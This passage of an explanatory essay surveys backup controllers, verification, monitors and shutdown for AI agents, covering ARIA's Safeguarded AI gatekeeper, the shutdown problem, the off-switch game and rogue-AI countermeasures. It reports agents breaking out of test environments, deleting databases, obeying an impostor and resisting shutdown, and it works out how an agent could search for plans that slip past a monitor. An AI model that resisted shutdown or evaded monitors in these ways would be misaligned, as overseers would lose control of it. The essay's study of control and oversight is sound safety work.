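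Asking for help still requires a mentor who knows which action is safe and a measure of distance that reflects the differences that matter. For deleting files or paying invoices, people often have this knowledge and can supply it one case at a time, which is much easier than listing every possible harm in advance. But nobody on duty has it for the synchronisation change, so asking them would not help.

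Asking for help also depends on a small safe set, the states in which the agent can safely wait. An agent can wait until Monday to delete a test database, but a car 40 metres from an obstacle can't wait for an answer, and nobody could have reviewed Knight Capital's orders one by one at nearly 1,500 a second. Even when a person could act in time, they may not, as when OpenAI delayed for more than five hours after an alert. An agent that asks for help therefore needs another backup until the answer arrives, unless doing nothing is safe.

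In the algorithm, the agent decides when a situation is unfamiliar enough to ask for help. That is reasonable if the agent follows the algorithm faithfully, but an untrusted task policy could treat a new situation as familiar and never ask. Engineers would therefore have to run the check outside the agent and block any action that skips it.

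## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its planned backup policy

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, planned a backup policy as part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The backup would take over whenever a verifier could not show that the main policy was safe. An agent that asks for help relies on someone to recognise danger case by case, whereas ARIA wanted to define danger in advance, precisely enough for mathematical proof.

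The plan comes from *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the thesis by the programme's first director, David Dalrymple. It starts from the premise that tests can show that an AI model is dangerous but give little confidence that it is safe, because users will try prompts that the testers did not.

### A model, a specification and a proof

Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", a system that keeps an AI within limits people have agreed on for a particular job. To build one, human experts and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the part of the world the job affects. They also write a safety specification, which defines the harms to avoid and sets a maximum probability for them. Teams of people then audit the model, because every later proof depends on it.

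An AI next looks for a proof that the policy doing the job meets the specification, assuming that the model is correct. For safety, the result might have the form

P(harm between t₀ and t₁, given that condition A holds at t₀) ≤ ε

where ε is the agreed limit. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. It must supply a certificate, a record detailed enough for a small and separately verified program to check.

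Engineers can represent uncertainty in the model as a probability if they know how often a component breaks, or as a range if they know only the limits of what might happen. With a range, the proof has to hold for everything in it, as the Simplex proof does for every disturbance in D.

Dalrymple wanted developers to train two policies for each job. The main policy performs well in ordinary conditions. The backup does the job less well but meets the specification in more situations. Verification can happen before deployment or, if there are too many cases to check in advance, while the system runs. For verification at runtime, Dalrymple cites Black-Box Simplex, which Mehmood and colleagues tested on simulated F-16s.

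The main and backup policies are both specialized. Developers might make the main policy by retraining or cutting down a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) until a verifier can check it. The backup in this plan therefore only has to constrain a narrow controller, not a general-purpose agent.

### Balancing an electricity grid

One use Dalrymple suggested is power dispatch, which means deciding from moment to moment how much each power station and battery should supply. The simplified example below uses invented numbers to show what engineers would have to model, prove and switch.

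Supply and demand on a grid have to match at all times. If supply falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. Suppose the grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and automatic equipment starts cutting off customers at 48.8. If a power station that was supplying P suddenly fails, and the remaining machines store energy E in their rotation, the frequency begins to fall at a rate of

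50 × P / (2E) hertz per second

With P at 1.5 gigawatts and E at 150 gigawatt-seconds, the rate is 0.25 hertz per second. Unless something replaces the lost power, customers start losing their supply in less than five seconds, which leaves too little time to ask anyone for help.

Batteries can replace lost power almost immediately, but gas power stations need half an hour to take over. To cover the loss of a 1.5-gigawatt station until then, the batteries must hold at least 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 gigawatt-hours.

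The grid model would include the frequency, the batteries' charge, the output of every station and the load on every line. It would also cover disturbances, such as changes in demand or wind and the failure of a station. Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to fit together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in the grid model.

The failure set contains the states in which customers get cut off. The backup policy keeps 0.75 gigawatt-hours in the batteries and uses it only to replace lost power, so the grid survives the loss of any one station. It may not survive the loss of two in the same half hour. Suppose there are 20 large stations, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in any half hour, independently of the others. There are 190 possible pairs, so the probability that two fail is at most

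190 × (1/10,000)² = 0.0000019

or about 1 in 530,000. The certificate would state this bound, on the condition that the batteries hold enough charge at the start. A year contains 17,520 half hours, so the bound allows roughly one such failure every 30 years.

Suppose the main policy is a neural network that trades the batteries' power for profit. The batteries hold 1.1 gigawatt-hours, and the network proposes to sell 1 gigawatt to a neighbouring country for the next half hour. The full sale would be unsafe even though the operator could stop it at any moment, because it would leave only 0.6 gigawatt-hours. If a large station then failed, the batteries would run out after 24 minutes, six minutes before the gas stations were ready. The verifier therefore rejects the full sale. It can certify the first 21 minutes, until the charge falls to 0.75 gigawatt-hours, and then the backup has to take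 over.

The weakest part of this guarantee is the assumption that stations fail independently. If a storm knocks out two of them together once in 100,000 half hours, customers lose power about every five years instead of every 30. The certificate would still pass its check because the mathematics is right. Switching to the backup would not help, since its guarantee comes from the same model.

Dalrymple anticipated part of this problem and wanted a run-time check that compares incoming data with the model's assumptions. Such a check would soon detect single stations failing more often than expected. It is much less likely to detect that two stations can fail together, because there may be no data on joint failures until one happens.

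### What the plan asked of a domain

Dalrymple listed criteria for choosing the first applications. A suitable problem had to be "known in principle", meaning scientists broadly agree on how the phenomenon works and can measure it in enough detail. Its difficulty should come from the number of components or the amount of computation. It also had to be "predictable in principle", so that small errors in the starting measurements would not ruin the forecast. Dalrymple also wanted problems that range in size from nearly trivial to beyond current methods, and that already have a working controller to compare against.

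An electricity grid fits all of these criteria well. Its physics is long established, and its operators measure it constantly and already have ways of running it. China's trading halts would have fit poorly, because traders' reactions to the rule were hard to predict and not a matter of settled science. Some areas on Dalrymple's list also seem to stretch the criteria. Weather is the standard example of a system sensitive to its starting conditions, and no scientific consensus explains how research projects unfold.

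The guarantees would be "domain-specific" and "finite-horizon", meaning that each covers one kind of job for a limited time, which was half an hour in the grid example. A controller could meet that guarantee every half hour for ten years while slowly wearing out the batteries that the backup needs. Engineers could prevent this by adding battery wear to the model, but they would have to think of it first, as they would with every other slow effect.

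Even in a suitable domain, building the model takes a lot of work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams joined the applications part of the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains while modelling those chains and looking for uses. The criteria exist to make this work possible, but they exclude most of what an open-ended agent does.

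### The dispute over modelling the world

A broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), removes those limits. It defines a family of methods that all combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Its 17 authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want the methods to work even for AI systems more intelligent than people. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possible outcomes.

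They argue that tests alone cannot give strong enough guarantees, because test results are a reliable guide only if later conditions resemble those of the test. In one of their examples, a self-driving car completes a million miles safely, but human drivers later get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The test result may then no longer hold. Powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself, so they think developers should assume that conditions will change.

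A common objection is that nobody can define harm formally. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm and causation are hard to define in general, but suggest using definitions that fit a particular context, or combining several specifications in case one is wrong. For the grid, a reasonable starting definition of harm is that customers get cut off. Combining specifications helps only if at least one of them covers the harm that occurs.

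As an example of a more general specification, Dalrymple proposes limiting the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This works well for a kitchen robot but not for a grid controller. If a grid controller did nothing, everyone would soon lose power, so a careless one that blacked out a town would have harmed almost nobody by this definition. Comparing the controller with the grid's current operators would be fairer, but the model would then have to predict what those operators would have done.

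The other main objection is that a world model seems only to move the uncertainty from the AI to the model. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, raises this with Dalrymple in *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). Dalrymple replies that the best scientific theories are simple, and that physicists have tested them far beyond the scales that matter for infrastructure. A proof may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but it would rest on assumptions that scientists can check. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists checking these assumptions with help from AI.

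Dalrymple also says that people wrongly expect a world model to be a simulator. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Similarly, the grid's certificate puts an upper bound on the risk of a blackout without predicting which station will fail.

Moving the uncertainty into a written model makes mistakes easier to find. Any engineer can challenge a one-line assumption that stations fail independently, whereas the same mistake inside a neural network might be impossible to find. But the reply is about scientific laws, and a world model also needs facts about the current state of the world. An operator can't use physics to work out which houses installed solar panels last month. Dalrymple's list of applications includes keeping the grid model up to date with new panels as a separate task.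 Software involves far more facts of this kind, such as which test database a colleague has connected to the live checkout page, and they can change within minutes. Nobody has found simple laws for how traders or voters react, either.

Dalrymple accepts a narrower version of the plan for superintelligent AI, limited to areas where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. The AI would stay in a sealed computer and solve only problems that have exactly one right answer. For example, people might ask it to design a face mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency, and add perhaps 50 ranked tie-breaking rules so that only one design is best. The AI could supply that design or refuse, but it could not hide anything in it. Dalrymple's rough personal estimate is that tasks of this kind produce 5% to 12% of GDP, which leaves out most of the economy.

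This version also needs no backup controller while the AI works, because the AI never acts on the world and a missing answer usually does no harm. A grid operator can't use this version for dispatch, because someone or something has to keep the power balanced until the AI answers.

### Guards around an AI component

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, call guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would rather trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards and backups that engineers can check by established methods.

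Their argument for this starts with how little testing can prove. Engineers want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion hours. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, so engineers also rely on understanding the design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours of successful testing can justify expecting another 10n hours without failure. Nobody understands a neural network well enough for such confidence, but people can understand a simple guard.

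Like a Simplex monitor, a guard needs well-defined safety requirements, and the techniques that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for enforcing acceptable behaviour also need a model of the world. This is a problem even in a car, because the guard may itself need machine learning to detect other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and several layers of guards, with conventionally engineered guards in the bottom layer.

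Bloomfield and Rushby make guards their main strategy for AI with a specific function. For general-purpose AI they put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. A guard for a general-purpose office agent would need a model of everything the agent might affect, including customers, colleagues and other companies' software, and no one has such a model. They add that resilience is not directly applicable where the harm is irreversible or threatens human existence. Neither strategy therefore covers general-purpose agents that could cause such harm, and these are the agents that most need a backup.

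Their view of AI is now partly out of date. They mainly treat AI as a component that makes mistakes, and expect the more immediate hazards to come from building it into other systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were dangerous because they were capable. A guard against random faults may not stop a component that looks for ways around it, so the guard also has to be secure against attack.

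Proofs about software have also become much easier to produce. Experts once needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer, in the proof language Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This result weakens the case for calling guaranteed safe AI speculative where the specification is that clear, but it does not make the outside world easier to model.

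### A change of course

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was supposed to develop the backup policy. It had set aside £18 million for one organisation to do the machine-learning work, but stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ARIA made this decision because each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than expected, so most of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive without a dedicated team. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

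ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, which include electricity grids, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA says AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. The projects it had already funded could continue to their planned end.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also gives a political reason: a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The original plan depended on such an agreement because a gatekeeper has no effect on an AI whose developer chooses not to use one. In the podcast, Dalrymple says that the method is still technically feasible but that countries and companies now have too little reason to slow down for it.

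None of these reasons concerns how well the backup policy would have worked. ARIA cancelled the contract before anyone could train one under it, so the programme produced no evidence either way on whether the idea works for a real grid.

The revised thesis keeps the design. Ammann describes possible later systems that consist of a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate for all three. Energy dispatch is still on the list of applications. HASH, the supply-chain company, says in its *Safeguarded AI* that it is still investing in machine learning that builds world models, a part of the programme that ARIA gave up.

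Ammann is cautious about proving directly that a neural network will keep a grid stable, and favours certificates that an AI learns. A Lyapunov function, for example, gives every state a number that is lowest when the system is in balance. If the controller makes that number fall at every step, the system keeps moving towards balance. Such a function may be very hard to find but fairly easy to check. Unlike ReGuard's learned safety values, it must be checked by a trusted program before it is relied on.

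As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects most of the remaining trust to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The thesis leaves open how far developers can rely on AI to help examine them, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

### Confining agents

Software comes closer to being "known in principle" than most of the world does, since people can read the code. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's May call for proposals, argues that the ways to attack a program over a network are limited and engineers could in principle describe them all. If they then proved that the program stays within its specification, attackers would have no network attack left to find. The argument excludes attacks that trick people, compromise suppliers or exploit badly configured systems. ARIA estimates that the attacks the argument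 does cover account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

Two of the six example projects in the call would place limits on AI systems. One is a verified runtime, the software layer in which an agent runs. An agent can use a tool, file or website only if it holds a capability, a digital token that nobody can forge. It can pass a capability, or a weaker version of it, to another agent, but it can't create a new one. ARIA assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, and a proof would show that even then the agent can do only what its capabilities allow.

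The PocketOS agent deleted a database with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. In such a runtime, it would have needed both the token and a capability to contact the part of Railway's system that deletes volumes. But if its owner had let it contact all of Railway, the token would still have worked. Somebody still has to decide which capabilities the job requires and grant only those.

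The runtime would have been less useful against OpenAI's test agents. They took over the shared service itself, and each agent would have held a capability for that service because it needed the service to install software. To prevent the takeover, engineers would have had to verify the service as well.

ARIA's other example is a verified output path. Every message, command or tool request from an AI would have to pass through a fixed series of checks, and a proof would show that the checks cannot be bypassed. The proof would not cover whether each check makes the right decision. In terms of the six conditions, this would help give the monitor and the switching rule lasting authority, but it would not supply a safe set or define what the monitor should reject.

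Both designs use refusal as their fallback, which works for a coding agent that can wait but fails for an agent that is balancing a power grid. Neither design needs a model of the world, because the proof covers only the software between the agent and everything else. They could therefore apply to open-ended agents, which the original gatekeeper could not. However, their guarantee is much weaker, because it limits what the agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

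ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and their stated aims include containing AI agents. In its funding call, ARIA planned for teams to work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one week in which an independent team attacks the result, and one week of review. ARIA included the attacks because a specification can be incomplete and a list of threats can omit real ones. The work is due to finish in November 2027.

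Even a perfect version of these systems would not have covered some of the 2026 incidents. Claude reached the real internet in four tests because of a configuration error, a problem that ARIA's argument excludes. A verified output path would have guaranteed that Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was checked, but not that the check would reject it.

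## Shutdown as the backup for a highly capable agent

Switching an AI agent off is the usual proposal when nobody has a better backup. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to "a halt in a safe state". Perez adds that lawmakers rarely define "safe state".

Under the safety proof's definition, shutdown, like refusal, is a valid backup only in states from which the world stays out of the failure set without the agent acting. But shutdown is more drastic than refusing a single action because it also prevents every later action, including those that would have finished or repaired the job.

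### An agent stopped halfway

Suppose a company closes its website at 2 a.m. so that an agent can move a million customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies each record, deletes the original, and reopens the site when it finishes. At 3 a.m., with 400,000 records moved, a monitor raises an alarm and the company switches the agent off. Neither database is now complete, and the site stays closed. If the failure set includes the site being closed when customers arrive at 8 a.m., someone must finish or reverse the move within five hours to avoid failure.

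The company could have planned the move so that shutdown was always safe. The agent would first copy every record without deleting any, while the site stayed open and its own software saved new changes to both databases. Changing one setting would then switch the site to the new database, and the company would delete the old one a week later. Whenever the agent was shut down, the site would have a complete database to use, either the old one before the switch or the new one after it. The company would have to store everything twice for a while.

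In some jobs, stopping abruptly can be dangerous. Perez notes that an abrupt stop at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises the same problem for an agent constructing a building. If the agent lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has started, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

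If the agent carries out such a procedure, the company is still trusting the task policy. If a separate program does it, engineers need a tested recovery policy for each kind of job, so shutdown is no longer the simple option.

### Processes that outlast the agent

An agent may also have started things that keep running after it is shut down. Suppose the migration agent has rented ten servers, handed part of the work to two other agents, and scheduled a nightly clean-up that deletes old records. Ending the agent's own process stops none of these, and the next clean-up could delete records that nobody has copied yet. Financial commitments can also remain after a shutdown, as Knight Capital's positions did.

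Perez's remedy relies on the fact that a model only produces requests, such as a request to send an email. Ordinary programs carry these out, using passwords and digital keys. Revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection therefore stops the activity whatever the model outputs. To cover the clean-up as well, engineers could give every process the agent starts a key that expires after ten minutes unless the company renews it. Each of those processes would then also have to be safe to stop.

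This works only for processes that need the company's keys. It would not affect a copy of the agent on someone else's computer, or data that an agent has already published, as agents did in the July 2026 break-in.

The company also has to control who can order a shutdown. Perez describes an agent that followed instructions from a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights.

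### The shutdown problem

A stranger could stop that agent because it was too obedient. Soares and colleagues worry about the opposite. An agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying on, so a capable one has a reason to disable its shutdown button, talk people out of pressing it, or build other agents that have no button. They ask how to design an agent without that reason, even if its programmers have specified its goal badly. Their agent has to meet five conditions:

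- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
- It creates other agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when told to, but it is hard to choose the size of the reward. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from finishing its work, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can give up one point to make sure that the button is pressed, or to make sure that it isn't.

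| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | **9** | 5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 14 | 12 | 9 | **13** |

An agent that gets a reward of 6 for shutting down blocks the button because carrying on is worth more to it, while a reward of 14 leads it to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it. Only a reward equal to the value of carrying on removes both incentives, and that value changes as the agent works.

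A technique called utility indifference adjusts the reward continually. Let U_N be the agent's score for its normal work and U_S its score for shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E means expected value. The agent's expected total is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by directly influencing the press. It also shuts down properly once someone presses the button, because the correction is already fixed and only U_S is left to maximise.

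However, the agent now chooses its earlier actions as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up any normal utility to make shutdown work. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. Making the machines obey the button would lower its utility from normal work by one point, while machines that ignored the button would lower U_S by 1,000 points in a shutdown. The correction f(a) would rise to cancel that loss, so the agent keeps the one point and builds machines that ignore the button. This violates the condition about other agents and successors.

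Indifference can also make the agent press its own button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and none for tails, so it expects 5. It can build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands on heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of getting heads.

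Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five conditions. They expected the coin problem to be easier to fix than the machinery problem, which comes from the conditions themselves. An agent that cares only about its normal goal until someone presses the button has no reason to look after the button. But an agent that puts protecting the button above everything else might spend all its time checking that it can still shut down.

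*Human Control* (2023) makes the target more precise by defining a property called shutdown instructability, and proves that this property implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and avoids harm to the user. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its second. An AI too weak to switch itself off does the work, while one strong enough to escape its limits shuts itself down. But the paper notes that such an AI might first launch other powerful systems to make sure it stays off, which is again the problem of agents that outlast the one being stopped.

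The Simplex design avoids the question of what the agent prefers by keeping the switch out of the agent's reach. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on this for an agent that is smarter than people, because the agent might get around limits that looked solid to its designers. They see no difficulty with weaker agents, since an agent that cannot think of disabling the shutdown button will not do it.

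### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and let the person decide, or switch itself off.

Suppose the migration agent estimates a 60% chance that moving the database tonight would benefit the company by 10, and a 40% chance that it would harm it by 10. The person knows which is true and decides correctly.

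| Agent's choice | If the move is good (60%) | If the move is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly rational person stops the action only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person to decide is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

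The advantage of waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the move is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. But if the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.4, and the agent bypasses the switch. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the agent leaves the switch alone only if the person is right more often than the agent expects to be right itself.

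Ignoring a shutdown command can be the correct decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is an agent that is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in how programmers set up the agent's possible goals can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. For example, if the programmers leave out the true goal, the agent may become certain of a false one and treat the person's objection as a mistake. Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works. This is close to the Simplex approach.

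*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person supervising it is perfectly rational, if the two see different information. For example, the migration agent may have seen that the old disk is about to fail, while the person sees only a risky migration at a busy time and would sensibly stop it. The more an agent knows that its supervisor doesn't, the more often this could happen.

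### Searching for a plan that passes

An agent doesn't have to disable the switch if it can avoid triggering it. Suppose a monitor wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans. If an agent searches 300 harmful plans and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Reducing this to 5% would require a monitor that passes at most about 1 in 5,800 harmful plans. If the agent could search 3,000 plans, the limit would be about 1 in 58,000.

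The agent also needs a way to find out which plans would pass. If it can learn this only by submitting them, the company can shut it down after the first rejection, and the chance of a harmful plan getting through falls back to 1%. Shutting it down after a rejection does not help if the agent can predict the monitor's decisions privately, for example because both are copies of the same model. The agent then submits only the plan that will pass, and the company never sees the other 299.

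The monitor's errors are often related. If the 300 plans are small variations on one idea, the monitor may pass all of them or none, and the chance that at least one passes stays at 1%. If they form ten groups that each pass or fail together, the chance is about 10%. An average of three plans pass in all these cases, but related errors group them into fewer, larger clusters. An agent that finds one weakness then has many plans that exploit it, so blocking only the plan that succeeded is not enough.

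The danger is much smaller if the agent is not searching for the monitor's mistakes. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful by accident and the monitor misses one harmful plan in 100, the chance that any given plan is harmful and passes is 1 in 100,000. However, an agent can search for mistakes unintentionally. Guardrails such as SafePred give the agent the reason a plan was rejected and let it try again. If the quickest way to finish a task is harmful, repeated revisions may produce a harmful version that the monitor no longer detects.

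### The argument from computability

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no monitor can, even in principle, catch every harmful plan. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

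No checker can always tell whether a program will harm people, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would tell us whether T stops.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is sound, but it rules out only a checker that never allows a harmful action and never blocks a harmless one. They call a machine containable if a control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. A backup controller's monitor may reject whatever it cannot verify, because it doesn't have to allow every harmless action.

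For example, a monitor could run each proposed program in isolation for up to a million steps and approve it only if it finishes in that time without doing anything harmful. The monitor would reject the program built from T, because that program either reaches the harmful step or runs out of time. It would also reject harmless programs that need more than a million steps, which would make the agent less useful but no less safe. Black-Box Simplex already works this way, since it keeps to its stored plan whenever a check takes too long.

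The same kind of theorem applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program accepts only one password. Engineers can still prove that a particular password checker works, because they can write one simple enough to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted programs, but argue that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. Their theorem does not prove this, but the objection is serious. The monitor in the example has to recognise harm, which for an open-ended agent requires a model of the world that nobody has. A monitor that rejected everything it couldn't verify would reject most of what such an agent proposed.

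### Switching off an AI that has spread

If an AI gets past its monitor and copies itself around the world, no single switch can shut it down. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assesses three responses to an AI that threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer chose options that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

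The most destructive shutdown option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each pulse would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, perhaps especially in large data centres. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

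Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies, but would not remove it. One option is to disable the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers store the same information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and satellites and private networks would still work. A shutdown would also leave people to fight the AI without the internet.

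The third option is to release other AI programs, either to find and delete the rogue AI or to use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be impossible to control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. These options also fail the test for a safe state, because modern societies depend on electricity and the internet. A world that has lost either could be in the failure set even after the AI is gone.

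The paper is a preliminary study of the worst case. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer expects to be the better choice when people know where the AI is running. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore apply only once an AI has spread.

### Keeping the agent where shutdown works

People can try to prevent an agent from getting that far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the risk of losing control depends heavily on where people deploy an AI system and what they permit it to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires. This advice is useful now because people can follow it without predicting what a model can do or is inclined to do.

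The migration agent, for example, needs access to two databases but doesn't need permission to rent servers, schedule jobs or create accounts. Without those permissions, it has far fewer ways to cause lasting harm, even if the monitor approves a bad plan. The company can also introduce the agent in stages, first on a copy of the database, then on 1% of the customers, then on the rest. At each stage, engineers can switch it off at random and check that everything it started has stopped and that the website still works. These drills test the switch and the design of the job, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that can recognise a drill and behave differently during it.

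Developers can still withdraw a model that runs only on servers they control. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and fully restored access on 1 July. The withdrawal worked, but it cut off far more people than the order required.

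Researchers also disagree about whether capable agents would resist shutdown at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual arguments need extra assumptions to show that agents would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. Staying on helps with many goals, but an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but both Perez and Thorstad caution against concluding that this is common in practice.

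Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to treat resistance to shutdown as inevitable. It is less useful to an engineer who needs a backup, because a backup has to work even when the agent's goals have turned out badly. The evidence a shutdown request provides also helps only if the agent cares about what people want and trusts their judgement, as in the off-switch game.

Thorstad also warns that protecting against resistance to shutdown can make agents less useful. One method trains an agent to have no preference between short and long runs, so that it has no reason to delay shutdown. If the agent could collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, it would choose each length half the time and average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. Limiting permissions also makes an agent less useful, but a company can adjust the limits for each job.

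In many real cases, nobody stops the system even when it isn't resisting. Perez used two language models to classify incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents in the final analysis. When a stop was possible but absent, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked a technical means of stopping, while for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, usually nobody had clear legal authority to stop the system. A database of harms will contain few cases where a stop prevented the harm, so the 80% probably exaggerates how often stopping fails. Still, the result suggests that many systems lack an ordinary, working off switch.

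Permissions also have to stay limited as agents improve. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give agents wider access and more important jobs, and warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access. Each new permission can be reasonable on its own and still make shutdown harder, either because the agent can reach more systems or because more people depend on it staying on.

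## Gradual loss of human influence: harm without a clear point of no return

Shutdown requires a particular system to switch off and a moment when someone can see that it has gone wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that may involve no such system or moment. In this scenario, people hand more and more work and decisions to AI because it is better or cheaper. Each handover may be sensible, and every AI may do what its users ask, but people end up with little influence over the society they live in.

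### How people could lose influence

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but not automatically. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also have influence because the systems need them. A company has to offer terms that workers will accept, and a government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army.

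If AI takes over this work, companies and governments have less reason to treat people well. People's deliberate choices also have less influence, because people without wages have less to spend, and officials can more easily ignore voters they don't depend on. Where the pursuit of profit or attention already works against human interests, AI may carry it out more effectively than people did. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

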